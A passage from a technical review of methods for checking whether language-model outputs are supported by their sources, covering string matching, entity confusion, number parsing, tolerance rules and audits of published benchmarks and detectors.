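In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of string matching on RAGTruth. They work for FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to businesses, and they tested a simplified version of their method instead of the company's product. The simplified version searches the source for the details in the response, using exact matching and fuzzy matching (which allows small differences). It also checks sums between fields and combines the results into a score.

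RAGTruth contains summaries, answers to questions, and texts written from structured data. Human annotators marked every span that the source contradicts or doesn't support. Răduță and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it had at least one such span. They chose the threshold on 15,090 training responses and tested on 2,700 others.

They report AUROC, which is the chance that a hallucinated response gets a worse score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.

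| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exact matching only | 0.627 |
| Exact and fuzzy matching with arithmetic | 0.640 |
| Language-model judge (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.843 |
| Language-model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.846 |

Adding fuzzy matching and arithmetic to exact matching helped little, and both versions performed far worse than the judges. Averaging the matching score with a judge's score gave slightly worse results than the judge's score alone.

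The matching method's F1 score of 0.556 is only a little higher than the 0.52 a program would get by flagging every response. About 35% of the test responses were hallucinated, so that program would have a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 1. The matching method's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 1,900 of the 2,700 responses, including roughly 64% of the clean ones. That makes *s* about 0.36 and *f* about 0.16.

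The results by task are similar. The shares flagged in this table also come from the published precision and recall.

| Task (900 responses each) | Hallucinated | Flagged by matching | F1 of matching | F1 of flagging everything | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from structured data | 64% | 94% | 0.776 | 0.78 | 0.667 |
| Summaries | 23% | 40% | 0.341 | 0.37 | 0.575 |
| Answers to questions | 18% | 78% | 0.338 | 0.30 | 0.569 |

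On structured data, matching flagged nearly all responses, and its F1 of 0.776 was slightly lower than flagging every response would have scored. Răduță and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a strong detector for such data. On summaries, it missed more than half of the hallucinated responses. The matching score carries some information, since setting aside the worst-scoring half of all responses raised the share without hallucinations from 65% to 76% among the rest.

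Their paper also gives example weights for checking a single value, such as the total on an invoice. The first two results below are theirs. The third applies the same weights to a case they don't work through, in which the model returns a real amount from another field, such as the subtotal.

| Signal | Correct total | Two digits swapped | Real amount from the wrong field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount occurs in the document | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
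| Amount is next to the expected label | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid currency format | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Plausible size | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Score | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the wrong amount passes because the other three signals together outweigh the label signal, which is the only one that tests whether the amount belongs with the label. Requiring the label match, instead of adding it to the other signals, would reject the amount in the third column. However, a subtotal printed close enough to "Total Due" may also pass the label check.

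### Names

An automatic check can wrongly label a claim as supported when the source uses the same name for something else. It can also flag a supported claim as unsupported because the source refers to the same thing by a different name.

Drugs have both brand names and generic names. *Faithful by Design* (2026) describes a search of an index, by drug name, for research abstracts on clinical trials. It found two abstracts for trastuzumab and none for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab, both widely used cancer drugs. The index was not up to date and covered few variants of the names. A checker that receives no evidence for a true claim will usually label it unsupported.

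Citations to related organisations cause similar false alarms. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), one question concerns a rating in PharmGKB, a database on genes and drug response. The system's answer cited both PharmGKB and CPIC, a linked body that publishes prescribing guidelines. An older scoring rule looked for the literal string "PharmGKB" and gave the CPIC citation no credit, but the newer rule accepts it as a primary source.

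A list of aliases fixes many of these cases, but it can also match names that refer to different things. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a heart condition, so a list that always expands it the same way will sometimes match the wrong disease. Treating CPIC and PharmGKB as equivalent is also a mistake when the claim is about which of them published something.

A check that compares only surnames passes "Jane Smith resigned" when the source reports that John Smith resigned. Edit distance doesn't solve this, because "John Smith" and "Joan Smith" differ by only one character in ten, a similarity of 0.90. Even comparing full names can fail when two people share one, like the two men called Dick Hanley in Chiang and Lee's example.

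Parent companies and subsidiaries often share part of a name. Suppose Northfield Ltd owns Northfield Energy. The claim "Northfield Energy revenue rose 12%" has five words, and the Northfield sentence contains four of them, so the claim gets an overlap of 0.80 even though the page gives no figures for Northfield Energy. The Point72 answer described earlier is a real example. It gave one member firm's shareholding as the whole group's.

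### Evidence about the wrong entity

An answer can also name the right thing but attach evidence about something else. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies this error in medical question answering. The systems tested use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. When someone asks about drug X, the answer may present trial results for drug Y as if they were about X. The results are real and the citation leads to a real document, so the answer passes checks for invented facts and citations.

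Caruzzo and colleagues built a benchmark with controlled changes in test conditions and ran 13 models on it. Under the hardest conditions, between 8% and 87% of responses made this error, depending on the model. Specialised medical training didn't protect against it, with rates as high as 86.7% among models that had such training. These conditions were designed to provoke the error, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in ordinary use.

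To find where the error comes from, they also removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models then stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug, but they invented claims instead. A check that catches only invented content would therefore detect the invented claims but miss the misattributed evidence, even though the same kind of question led to both.

To get a more realistic rate, they tested a deployed system on 740 drug-disease pairs. The error appeared in 7.8% of them (about 58). The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs.

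Their remedy is to check whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. This check had 97.0% precision and 98.7% recall, measured against human labels and adjusted for how they chose the sample. If those figures held for the 740 pairs, the check would catch about 57 of the 58 errors and raise about two false alarms. The figures cover only this type of error, and a claim about the right drug can still misstate the evidence.

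Caruzzo and colleagues state that no existing framework includes such a check. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, describes a related method. The method measures how well the entities in a response align with the retrieved evidence, and tests whether the result stays stable when the evidence changes slightly.

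### Entity identifiers

Another remedy is to give each entity an identifier and compare identifiers instead of names. "Keytruda" and "pembrolizumab", the brand and generic names of one drug, then share an identifier, while Northfield Ltd and Northfield Energy have different ones. To catch evidence about the wrong entity, the program has to identify the subject of both the claim and the evidence. If a passage refers only to "the drug", the program may need the document's title or an earlier sentence to work out which drug is meant.

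In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested identifiers as part of a method called TeQHallu. A language model builds a database from the source documents, then writes queries for the claims in the response. It compares the query results with the response and the original text, and decides whether the response contains a hallucination.

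Several versions were tested on RAGTruth, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. A strict version compared the sets of entity identifiers directly and left the language model out of the final decision. The figures below are percentages averaged over the three tasks, with "hallucinated" as the positive class. The first row is calculated from the share of hallucinated responses in each task.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
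|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 34.9 | 100 | 48.5 |
| Strict comparison of identifiers | 39.9 | 51.3 | 39.7 |
| Asking the model directly, without a database | 48.2 | 95.4 | 61.6 |
| Model decides, with identifiers as information | 62.4 | 80.1 | 69.7 |
| Full TeQHallu | 61.7 | 88.9 | 71.3 |

The strict comparison missed about half of the hallucinated responses, and most of its flags were false alarms, so its F1 score was lower than if it had flagged every response. Vukovic and colleagues call it too rigid. A response can name all the right entities but get their relationships wrong, or it can mention something that the source supports but the database lacks. Identifiers worked much better when given to a model that also read the text.

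Building the database can lose information from the source, as it did for 22 of 150 documents checked by hand. Helped by its access to the original text, the full method still gave the right label in 14 of those 22 cases, but it gave the wrong label in the other 8.

Even the full method can be stricter than a human reader. In one example, the source lists rye and barley under "Gluten-Containing Grains and Their Derivatives", and the response names rye flour and barley flour as foods with gluten. TeQHallu flagged both flours because the database had no entries for them, although many readers would accept that the source supports both claims.

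## Reading and comparing numbers

Text matching compares numbers as strings of characters. It can miss that "$4.8 billion", "$4,800 million" and a table cell of 4,800 under the heading "$ millions" are the same amount. It can also match "2%" to "12%", because the second string contains the first. A better check converts both numbers to values before comparing them. This takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can cause false support or a false alarm.

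### Finding the number and reading its sign

The program has to find where each number begins and ends. A plain search for "2%" matches the end of "12%", so the Northfield page appears to support "revenue rose 2%". Requiring the complete number to match prevents this, but a program that reads only unbroken runs of digits will split the table's "1,920" into 1 and 920 and find no match for a correct claim that writes the figure as "1920".

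Points and commas in numbers mean different things in different languages. In English, 1.234 is a little more than one, but in German the point separates thousands, so it means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four. If a German source gives a weight of 1.234 kg and an English claim copies it unchanged, a check that compares strings accepts the claim, although the claimed weight is a thousand times too small. The same check wrongly rejects the correct English version, "1,234 kg". A program can't tell which reading is right from the characters alone, so it needs the document's language or a clearer number from the same page, such as "1.234,56". The scorer in *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on numbers in Norwegian law, reads both Norwegian and English separators.

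Accountants often put negative numbers in brackets, so "(120)" in a column of operating profits means a loss of 120. If a parser drops the brackets, the check wrongly passes the claim "operating profit was $120 million". If the parser keeps them, the check can still reject the correct claim "an operating loss of $120 million", because it reads the cell as −120 but the claim as +120, with the sign expressed only by the word "loss". In their benchmark of financial agents, Zhu and colleagues ignore signs when comparing numbers with the reference value, because filings print cash outflows as negative numbers. They check a direction given in words, such as "fell by", only against the agent's own inputs.

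### Scale

The heading of the Northfield table gives the unit as millions of dollars, so the cell 1,140 means $1.14 billion. The claim "Americas revenue was $1,140" copies the digits but is a million times too small. A check that compares only digits passes this claim and rejects the correct "$1.14 billion".

The scale is often stated far from the number, in a heading, a footnote or even a rule about dates. On Form 13F, which large investment managers use to report their holdings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), values are in thousands of dollars in filings before 3 January 2023 and in dollars after that. Zhu and colleagues use this change as one of the traps in their benchmark. Companies also make scale mistakes, even in machine-readable tags. SEC staff questioned one company in a letter reproduced in Deloitte's *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Their XBRL Disclosures*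 and dated 7 September 2023 by Conventus Law. The company's cover page and balance sheet tagged the same number of shares with very different values, apparently because one gave the whole amount and the other gave thousands.

Zhu and colleagues' value check deliberately ignores scale. It accepts any number that equals the printed one times a power of 1,000, and the binding check handles the unit. A system that used only the value check would accept "$1,140" for $1,140 million.

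Some checks search for several versions of each number. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that extracts measurements of solar cells from research papers, then searches each paper for the values it extracted. For an efficiency of 21.3%, it accepts "21.3", "21.30", "21%" or "0.213". For 0.548 volts, it also accepts "548", the same voltage in millivolts. If it finds none of these, it removes the value as a hallucination.

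Each extra version of a number that a check accepts prevents some false alarms but lets more errors through. If the check accepts rounded values and the paper contains "21%", extracted values such as 20.6% and 21.4% can pass. Accepting "548" only when "mV" follows it would be safer than accepting the digits alone.

The same database also checks entries against a physical formula. A solar cell's efficiency should equal its current density times its voltage times a quantity called the fill factor, divided by the power of the incoming light. A voltage with the wrong scale breaks this relation even if its digits appear in the paper. Of 4,279 entries extracted by language models, 99.6% satisfy the relation within 0.2%, compared with 82.2% of 40,640 entries collected by people. But the system enforces this test when it adds new entries, so the 99.6% doesn't measure how accurately the models extract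 data.

### Units and years

A profit margin that goes from 10% to 12% rises by 2 percentage points, or by 20%. If the source reports a rise of 2 percentage points, a parser that treats "percentage points" and "%" as the same unit passes the claim "the margin rose 2%", although a 2% rise would only take the margin to 10.2%. A parser that distinguishes the two units but can't convert between them flags the correct claim "the margin rose 20%" as unsupported.

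Published scoring rules treat units differently. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, counts 0.12 as wrong when the answer is 0.125, unless the answer key declares a tolerance. Yet it ignores currency symbols and percent signs, so "$12" and "12%" would match. This may do little harm when the question specifies the unit, but a claim taken from free text has no such question. *SciExplore* (2026), which tests research agents, converts units when the conversion is unambiguous and treats conflicting units as a mismatch. It accepts 0.25 for 25% only if the number is clearly a percentage, and it counts uncertain cases as mismatches.

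A checking program should treat years separately from quantities. If it applies a 5% tolerance to 2024, it will accept any year from about 1923 to 2125, so it will match "in 2023" with "in 2024". *ChartQAPro* (2025), a benchmark of questions about charts, allows a 5% error on other numbers but requires an exact match for years. Exact matching can still reject a supported claim if the source uses "FY24" and the program doesn't recognise it as the financial year 2024.

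### Calculated figures

Some claims give figures that the source doesn't print, so the program has to calculate them. Asia's revenue rose from $1,480 million in 2023 to $1,740 million in 2024, an increase of $260 million. Dividing that increase by the 2023 figure gives 17.6%, which rounds to 18%. If the program divides by the 2024 figure by mistake, it gets 14.9%. It then passes the wrong claim "Asia's revenue rose 15%" and flags the correct claim "Asia's revenue rose 18%".

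A calculation with correct arithmetic can still give the wrong answer if it uses the wrong inputs. The value check in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark tests whether each input matches the digits in its source and whether the agent's formula gives the stated result. A separate check has to establish that the inputs and formula fit the question.

### Tolerance

The program finally has to decide how close two values must be. Many chart benchmarks use a rule called relaxed accuracy, which allows a relative error of 5%. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) writes it as

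|*y* − *ŷ*| / max(|*y*|, 10⁻⁸) ≤ 0.05

where *y* is the correct value and *ŷ* is the answer. Around $4.8 billion, this accepts everything from $4.56 billion to $5.04 billion. "Revenue was $4.6 billion" would pass, although no rounding of 4.8 gives 4.6. Allowing no tolerance causes the opposite problem. The exact growth in Northfield's revenue is 11.63%, so a program that calculates it would flag "revenue rose 12%".

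The 5% rule comes from a task in which exact answers are hard to get. In *ChartAgent*, Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers questions about charts, many of which don't print their values. They justify the tolerance by saying that reading a value from a bar or line is imprecise. That reason doesn't apply when the source prints the number.

The choice of tolerance can also change how far apart two systems appear. Kaur and colleagues report these accuracies on ChartBench, a set of chart questions:

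| Tolerance | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartAgent | 40.2% | 59.8% | 67.8% | 71.4% | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 42.1% | 46.5% | 54.5% | 57.8% | 63.5% |

ChartAgent leads by one point at a tolerance of 0.1% and by almost 18 points at 1%. In the same comparison, the accuracy of another system, DePlot, falls from 41.4% to 40.3% when the tolerance widens from 5% to 10%. This looks wrong, because a wider tolerance can't make a correct answer incorrect. Something else must have changed between those two measurements.

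A tolerance also has to be smaller than the gap between the right value and the nearest wrong one. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tests how language models answer vague financial questions. One of its studies covers ten investment funds, each with figures for two plans, and accepts figures within 5% of the reference or 0.5 points, whichever is larger. For one fund, the two plans' figures were 0.75 points apart and the tolerance was 0.74 points, so the wrong plan's figure only just failed. The study therefore uses the label in the answer, instead of the number, to decide which plan the answer is about.

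The gap is smaller still on the Northfield page, where Asia's 2024 revenue was $1,740 million and Europe's 2023 revenue was $1,750 million, a difference of 0.6%. Even a check with a 1% tolerance accepts the wrong claim "Asia's 2024 revenue was $1,750 million".

Guo and colleagues tested their financial checker on 50 claims whose wrong values were within 5% of the right ones. A flat 5% tolerance would pass all 50. The errors the checker missed were mostly percentages off by up to 0.3 percentage points, or currency amounts within 2% of the correct value. With numerical thresholds added, the checker caught 89% of the near misses, up from 71.4%, but its false alarm rate rose by 8.3 percentage points.

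Words such as "about" and "at least" change what a claim means, so they should also change how a check compares the numbers. Northfield's revenue of $4.8 billion supports the claim "revenue was at least $4.5 billion", but a check for equality within 5% flags it because the numbers differ by more than 6%. The same check passes "revenue was at least $5 billion", which is false according to the page, because 5 is within 5% of 4.8.

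"About" has no fixed meaning, so a language model left to judge it may interpret it loosely. In a case from *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a model checks a citation that gives a figure of 300. It correctly subtracts 1,315 from 1,593 to get 278 but, with no stated limit to apply, accepts 300 as "a reasonable approximation". The difference is 7.9%, so even the 5% rule would have rejected it.

### Matching rules in Proof-Carrying Numbers

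*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a method for applications that answer questions from databases, with explicit rules for deciding when two numbers match. The language model tags each number with a pointer to a database record that contains a reference value, a unit, an entity and a date. The program that displays the answer marks the number as verified only if it matches the record under these rules. Numbers without a tag can still appear, but they are never marked as verified.

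Let *v*\* be the value in the record and *v̂* the displayed number, converted to the record's unit. A policy lists which of these rules apply:

| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | *v̂* = *v*\* |
| Rounded to *d* decimal places | round_*d*(*v̂*) = round_*d*(*v*\*) |
| Scale alias | *v̂* · *s* = *v*\* for some *s* in an approved set *S* |
| Tolerance | \|*v̂* − *v*\*\| ≤ max(*δ*, *ρ*\|*v*\*\|), and the text includes a word such as "about" |

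The exact rule is the strictest and accepts only the recorded number. If the record is $4.8 billion, a claim that correctly rounds it to "$5 billion" fails.

The rounding rule can accept wrong numbers because it rounds both the recorded number and the displayed one. If *d* is 0, a record of 4.8 becomes 5, and so does every displayed number between 4.5 and 5.5. The rule therefore correctly accepts "$5 billion" but wrongly accepts "$5.4 billion". Rounding only the record, to the precision of the displayed number, would accept the first and reject the second.

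The alias rule handles scales such as thousands and millions. If the record is 1,140,000,000 dollars and *S* includes a factor of one million, the displayed number 1,140 passes. The formula doesn't require the word "million" to appear beside the number, so "Americas revenue was $1,140" also passes. Solatorio's example of *S* lists "K" and "thousand" next to 10³, which suggests that the factor should apply only when the word or abbreviation appears. A program has to enforce that condition separately, or apply the scale word when it reads the number and then require an exact match.

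The tolerance rule has an absolute limit, *δ*, and a relative limit, *ρ*, and uses whichever allows more. With *ρ* = 0.05 and a small *δ*, "about $4.6 billion" passes against 4.8, while "$4.6 billion" without a qualifier fails. The absolute limit can let wrong claims pass when the source value is near zero. If growth was 0.1% and *δ* is 0.5 percentage points, the accepted range runs from −0.4% to 0.6%, so a claim of "about −0.3%" passes even though it describes a decline.

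A number needs to pass only one of the permitted rules. If a policy includes both the tolerance rule and rounding to whole numbers, "$5.4 billion" passes under the rounding rule, even without the word "about". Solatorio proves that making a policy stricter can remove verified numbers but never add them. The proof that every verified number matches a record guarantees a match only under the chosen policy.

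In the introduction, Solatorio treats 6% as an error when the official figure for growth in the Philippines is 5.7%, but a policy given later, which allows rounding to whole numbers, verifies 6 for the same record. The formula would also verify 6.4. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish suitable rules with their data, such as exact equality for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth.

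### Two published scoring rules

To score answers about charts, Kaur and colleagues first have GPT-4o standardise the correct answer and the system's answer. Ordinary code then compares the numbers, allowing a 5% tolerance. They use code for this step because a language model may apply the tolerance inconsistently.

Under the standardising prompt, the model must convert "21K" to 21,000 when the other number is 21,000. But if only one number has a scale word and the other isn't clearly scaled, the model must remove the word and compare what remains. "16M" and "16" become 16 and 16, and "170.0" and "160 million" become 170 and 160. This makes sense if the chart's axis is in millions and the answer key stores only the axis numbers. In a grounding check, the same rule would pass the claim "Americas revenue was $1,140" when the source gives "$1,140 million".

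Kaur and colleagues checked 100 examples per dataset by hand and found the standardised numbers accurate in over 97% of cases. If they judged accuracy by the rules in the prompt, this result would show that GPT-4o followed those rules, but not that the rules suit other tasks.

*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI search agents in which a language model checks the agents' claims against web pages. Under the prompt's rules, two numbers with the same number of digits must be identical, but rounding is acceptable when the number of digits differs. In the prompt's examples, 100 and 110 don't match, but 100.1 and 100 do.

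The number of digits is a poor guide to whether one number is a rounded version of another. A rule that accepts rounding only when the two numbers have different numbers of digits rejects 100 as a rounded version of 99.6, because both have three. It also rejects "$1,700 million" as a rounded version of $1,740 million. The rule can also produce false support, because it doesn't specify which number may be the rounded one. If the source gives growth of 5% and the claim gives 5.4%, the rule can accept the claim because the numbers differ in length and 5.4 rounds to 5, even though the source never gave the decimal.

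Another DailyReport prompt compares claims with the pages they cite. It counts a claim as supported if the page contains its facts or data "fully or partially", and it accepts rounded data. A claim with two figures could therefore pass even if the page contains only one of them. This may inflate the reported share of claims that agree with their citations, which ranges from 74% to 91% across the systems tested.

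### Rules and trained models on different types of error

A label of "unsupported" doesn't reveal whether the unit, the scale or something else is wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested whether programs can tell these errors apart. The benchmark has 1,500 pairs, each with a sentence from a scientific paper and a summary of it. Each summary belongs to one of five classes:

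| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same quantities, perhaps in other units | 95 °C becomes 368.15 K |
| Unit error | The unit measures a different kind of thing | 12 nM becomes 12 mg/mL |
| Scale error | The value is wrong by a factor of ten or more | 92% becomes 9.2% |
| Relation error | A reversed comparison, a value for the wrong entity or a smaller change in value | "after 24 h" becomes "after 48 h" |
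| Unsupported | An added superlative, cause or claim of significance | "the highest ever reported" |

A language model wrote the summaries from 741 source sentences. Two models labelled the summaries, and a third model's label was used in the 140 cases where the first two differed. A human check confirmed 47 of 50 labels, and the other three were borderline between scale and relation errors.

Zhang built a rule-based checker that works in stages. A library called quantulum extracts each number and its unit. The program then standardises the units, so that "M" becomes mol/L, and pairs each quantity in the summary with one in the source. Another library, Pint, supplies the unit conversions. If two paired quantities have different physical dimensions, such as a length and a weight, the label is "unit error". If the dimensions agree, the program computes

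|log₁₀(*q*ₛ / *q*ₑ)|

where *q*ₛ is the quantity in the summary and *q*ₑ the one in the source. A result of 1 or more means that they differ by at least a factor of ten, so the label is "scale error". The program also looks for reversed comparisons, swapped entities and phrases such as "statistically significant" that appear only in the summary. If no test finds a problem, it labels the summary correct.

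This threshold works for labeling scale errors, but it is far too loose for deciding whether a source supports a claim. The published pseudocode doesn't test for smaller changes in value, so a claim of "$9.6 billion" would pass against a source figure of "$4.8 billion" if nothing else were wrong.

Zhang compared these rules with existing checkers, general language models and ModernBERT, a small model that Zhang trained on the benchmark. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five classes. The last column shows how often each system accepted correct summaries after Zhang rewrote their quantities in equivalent units.

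| System | Macro-F1 | Equivalent units accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, the best of six existing checkers | 0.295 | not reported |
| Quantity extraction and unit rules only | 0.385 | not reported |
| Full rule-based checker | 0.537 | 48.1% |
| ModernBERT, trained on the benchmark | 0.899 | 36.5% |
| ModernBERT, also trained on equivalent units | 0.902 | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.908 | 83.4% |
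| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.973 | not reported |

Claude Opus 4.7 also settled the disputed labels, which probably helped its score. ModernBERT had an advantage over the existing checkers because it trained on examples from the same benchmark.

All six existing checkers scored zero on scale errors, which contributed to their low scores, but the scoring method made any other result impossible. The checkers only decide whether a claim is supported, so Zhang had to map their answers onto five classes. "Supported" became "correct". For other answers, a program chose "unsupported" if it found an added trigger phrase, "relation error" if it found a reversed comparison, and "unit error" in all remaining cases. It could never choose "scale error", so the zeros don't support the conclusion in Zhang's main text that none of the checkers detects a wrong magnitude.

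A checker could therefore reject every summary with a scale error and still score zero on that class, which would limit its macro-F1, the average of five class scores, to 0.8. Zhang's appendix explains the mapping but treats the result as a limitation of two-label checkers, which can't name the error. To judge them as grounding checks, we would need to know how many summaries with scale errors they accepted, which Zhang doesn't report. MiniCheck's F1 of 0.714 on correct summaries implies that it accepted at most about 23% of all the summaries with errors. But VeriFastScore, another of the six, has the same scores as a program that labels everything correct, so it probably accepted nearly everything.

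ModernBERT raised many false alarms when correct summaries were rewritten in equivalent units. It accepted 96.7% of the summaries before the rewriting, but only 36.5% of the 181 versions with converted units. Of the 115 it mislabelled, it marked 99 as scale errors. Zhang then added about 155 converted examples to each training run, which raised the acceptance rate for converted versions to 98.2%. The same code made the training examples and the test versions, so the gain shows that the model learned these conversions, but not that it can handle units in general.

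Results on outside data were more mixed. Zhang ran both versions of ModernBERT on 206 scientific claims from another benchmark, SciFact-Open. After the repair, the share of supported claims that the model accepted (*s*) rose from 62.9% to 71.4%. The share of contradicted claims that it caught fell from 97.0% to 95.1%, so *f* rose from about 3% to 5%. These figures imply that the repaired model accepted nine more supported claims and two more contradicted ones.

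The full rule-based checker accepted only 48.1% of the converted quantities, although it had a unit library. The library can convert a quantity only after the checker has extracted it, recognised its unit and paired it with the right quantity in the source.

### An audit of a financial detector

Li and Liu audited the automatic detector they used to find invented amounts in financial summaries. The detector looks separately for amounts with a currency sign, such as "USD 1.3 billion", and amounts without one, such as "3.3 billion". Two people labelled a sample of the outputs, and Li and Liu compared the detector's results with the labels both people agreed on.

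| Type of amount | Unsupported outputs missed | Clean outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a currency sign | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 7 of 54 (13.0%) |
| Without a currency sign | 34 of 73 (46.6%) | 2 of 53 (3.8%) |

Of the 34 missed outputs, 32 came from sources that contained no absolute amounts. For such sources, the study's main results show a 0% rate of invented amounts without a currency sign in all three models. The audit shows that this 0% rate is at least partly due to the detector's misses.

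Some of these misses may depend on how the annotators counted errors. They often disagreed about whether the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" is a separate error from the full amount. The currency pattern missed only one output, so it probably flagged many of the same summaries. The 46.6% is therefore the miss rate for one class of error, and the share of bad summaries that escaped both patterns is probably lower.

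Six of the seven false alarms over currency were correctly copied amounts that the pattern flagged because of their "$X million" format. Converting both amounts to numerical values before comparing them should prevent this. The audit left out the outputs on which the annotators disagreed, 8 for amounts with a currency sign and 24 for amounts without one. These were probably harder to judge, so the detector's error rates on the whole sample could be higher.

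### A comparison procedure

The following procedure avoids most of the errors described above:

1. Extract whole numbers from the claim and the source, along with any brackets, signs and nearby words. Include numbers written as words.
2. Use the document's language to interpret points and commas. If "1.234" could still mean two things, mark it as unreadable.
3. Work out the sign from minus signs, brackets and words such as "loss" or "fell".
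4. Multiply by the scale given beside the number, in the table heading or in a note. If a table's scale is missing, don't assume that it is 1.
5. Attach a unit. Keep percentages, percentage points, currencies and years separate, and convert only between units of the same kind.
6. If the claim gives a calculated figure, apply the formula to the unrounded inputs and round only at the end.
7. Compare the claim's value *c* with the source's value *v*, using the claim's wording to choose the rule.
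8. Return "match", "mismatch" or "unreadable", and never count "unreadable" as supported. The scorer in *norregel* has a similar class for answers with no number or more than one.

Step 7 needs a rule for each kind of wording:

- No qualifier: round *v* to the precision shown in *c*, and require the result to equal *c*.
- "About": require |*c* − *v*| ≤ *ρ*|*v*|, with *ρ* chosen in advance.
- "At least": require *v* ≥ *c*.
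- "More than": require *v* > *c*.

Whole numbers that end in zeros need a convention, because "1,700" may be exact or rounded to the nearest hundred. The examples below treat such numbers as exact unless the claim has a qualifier, and they use *ρ* = 0.03. A match shows only that the values agree, so a separate check must confirm the row and period.

| Claim | Value from the Northfield page | Result |
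|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose 2%" | 12% | Mismatch |
| "Americas revenue was $1,140" | $1,140,000,000 | Mismatch |
| "Americas revenue was $1.1 billion" | $1.14 billion, which rounds to 1.1 | Match |
| "Revenue was $4.6 billion" | $4.8 billion | Mismatch |
| "Revenue was at least $4.5 billion" | $4.8 billion | Match |
| "Revenue was at least $5 billion" | $4.8 billion | Mismatch |
| "Asia's revenue was about $1,700 million" | $1,740 million, a difference of 2.3% | Match |
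| "Asia's revenue rose 18%" | 17.6%, which rounds to 18% | Match |
| "Asia's 2024 revenue was $1,750 million" | $1,740 million | Mismatch |

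## Numbers in tables and filings

A careful number comparison shows only that two values agree. A presence check doesn't even test which number in the source the claim should match, so it works badly for documents full of tables, such as annual reports, which contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

### Matches by chance

Suppose a source contains 500 three-digit numbers drawn evenly from the 900 values between 100 and 999, and a model invents a three-digit number. Each number in the source has a 1 in 900 chance of equalling the invented one. The chance that at least one of them does is

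1 − (1 − 1/900)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.43

A tolerance makes a match much more likely. If the invented number is 500 and the check allows an error of 1%, any of the 11 whole numbers from 495 to 505 will match:

1 − (1 − 11/900)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

On average, about six numbers in the source match the invented value. The tolerance covers fewer whole numbers when the value is smaller. An invented 150 matches only 149, 150 and 151, so its chance of matching at least one number in the source is 81%.

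Numbers in real accounts tend to start with small digits, a pattern known as Benford's law. If the 500 numbers follow this law, each one equals *n* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*n*). An invented 150 then has a 76% chance of exactly matching at least one of them, and an invented 900 has a 21% chance. If the invented numbers follow the same law, the average chance is about 51%.

Totals often appear in several tables, which lowers the chance of an accidental match. If the 500 numbers include only 300 different values, an invented number drawn uniformly at random matches one of them 33% of the time.

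Long numbers rarely match exactly by chance. If a source contains 500 six-digit numbers, an invented six-digit number has about a 0.06% chance of matching one of them. But a percentage tolerance removes this protection because the range of accepted values grows with the number. For an invented value near 500,000, a 1% tolerance raises the chance of a match to 99.6%.

These calculations assume that the invented number is unrelated to the source. But models often copy a real number from the source and attach it to the wrong thing, and then a match is certain.

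### Copying from the wrong cell

Even with no tolerance, a presence check would pass the false claim "Asia's 2024 revenue was $1,750 million", because 1,750 is on the Northfield page as Europe's 2023 figure. The table has six revenue figures, so for a claim about any one of them, the five wrong figures would pass too. In a table with 30 rows and three years, 89 wrong figures would pass.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, Agand (2026) creates wrong answers to train a checker. A program takes a correct answer about a table and replaces its number with one from a neighbouring cell. A number from the same row is usually for the wrong year, and a number from the same column is for the wrong line item. Agand argues that these swaps resemble the mistakes of real financial systems more closely than falsehoods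 written by a language model on request do. Some altered answers are true by accident, so a second model reviews the altered answers.

The same number can also appear twice in a table with different meanings. *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* (Smink, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, describes a model that read a table of yearly balances and gave the balance at the end of 2014 as $1,701 million instead of $1,171 million. The number 1,701 was the closing balance for 2013, so it was also the opening balance for 2014. A check that looks for 1,701 in the 2014 column will find it, and must also read the row label to catch the mistake.

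Checking only whether a statement's terms appear in the source table can make every model look nearly perfect. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), language models wrote general statements about tables, and all the models scored between 99.5% and 100% on a test of whether the statements referred only to variables, entities, categories and values in the table. The study measured logical accuracy separately, because a statement can refer only to things in the table and still be wrong about them.

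### Structure lost in conversion

A program can only check a number's row and column if it still has them. Many systems convert documents to plain text first, which can turn the Northfield table into this:

> Revenue, $ millions 2024 2023 Europe 1,920 1,750 Asia 1,740 1,480 Americas 1,140 1,070

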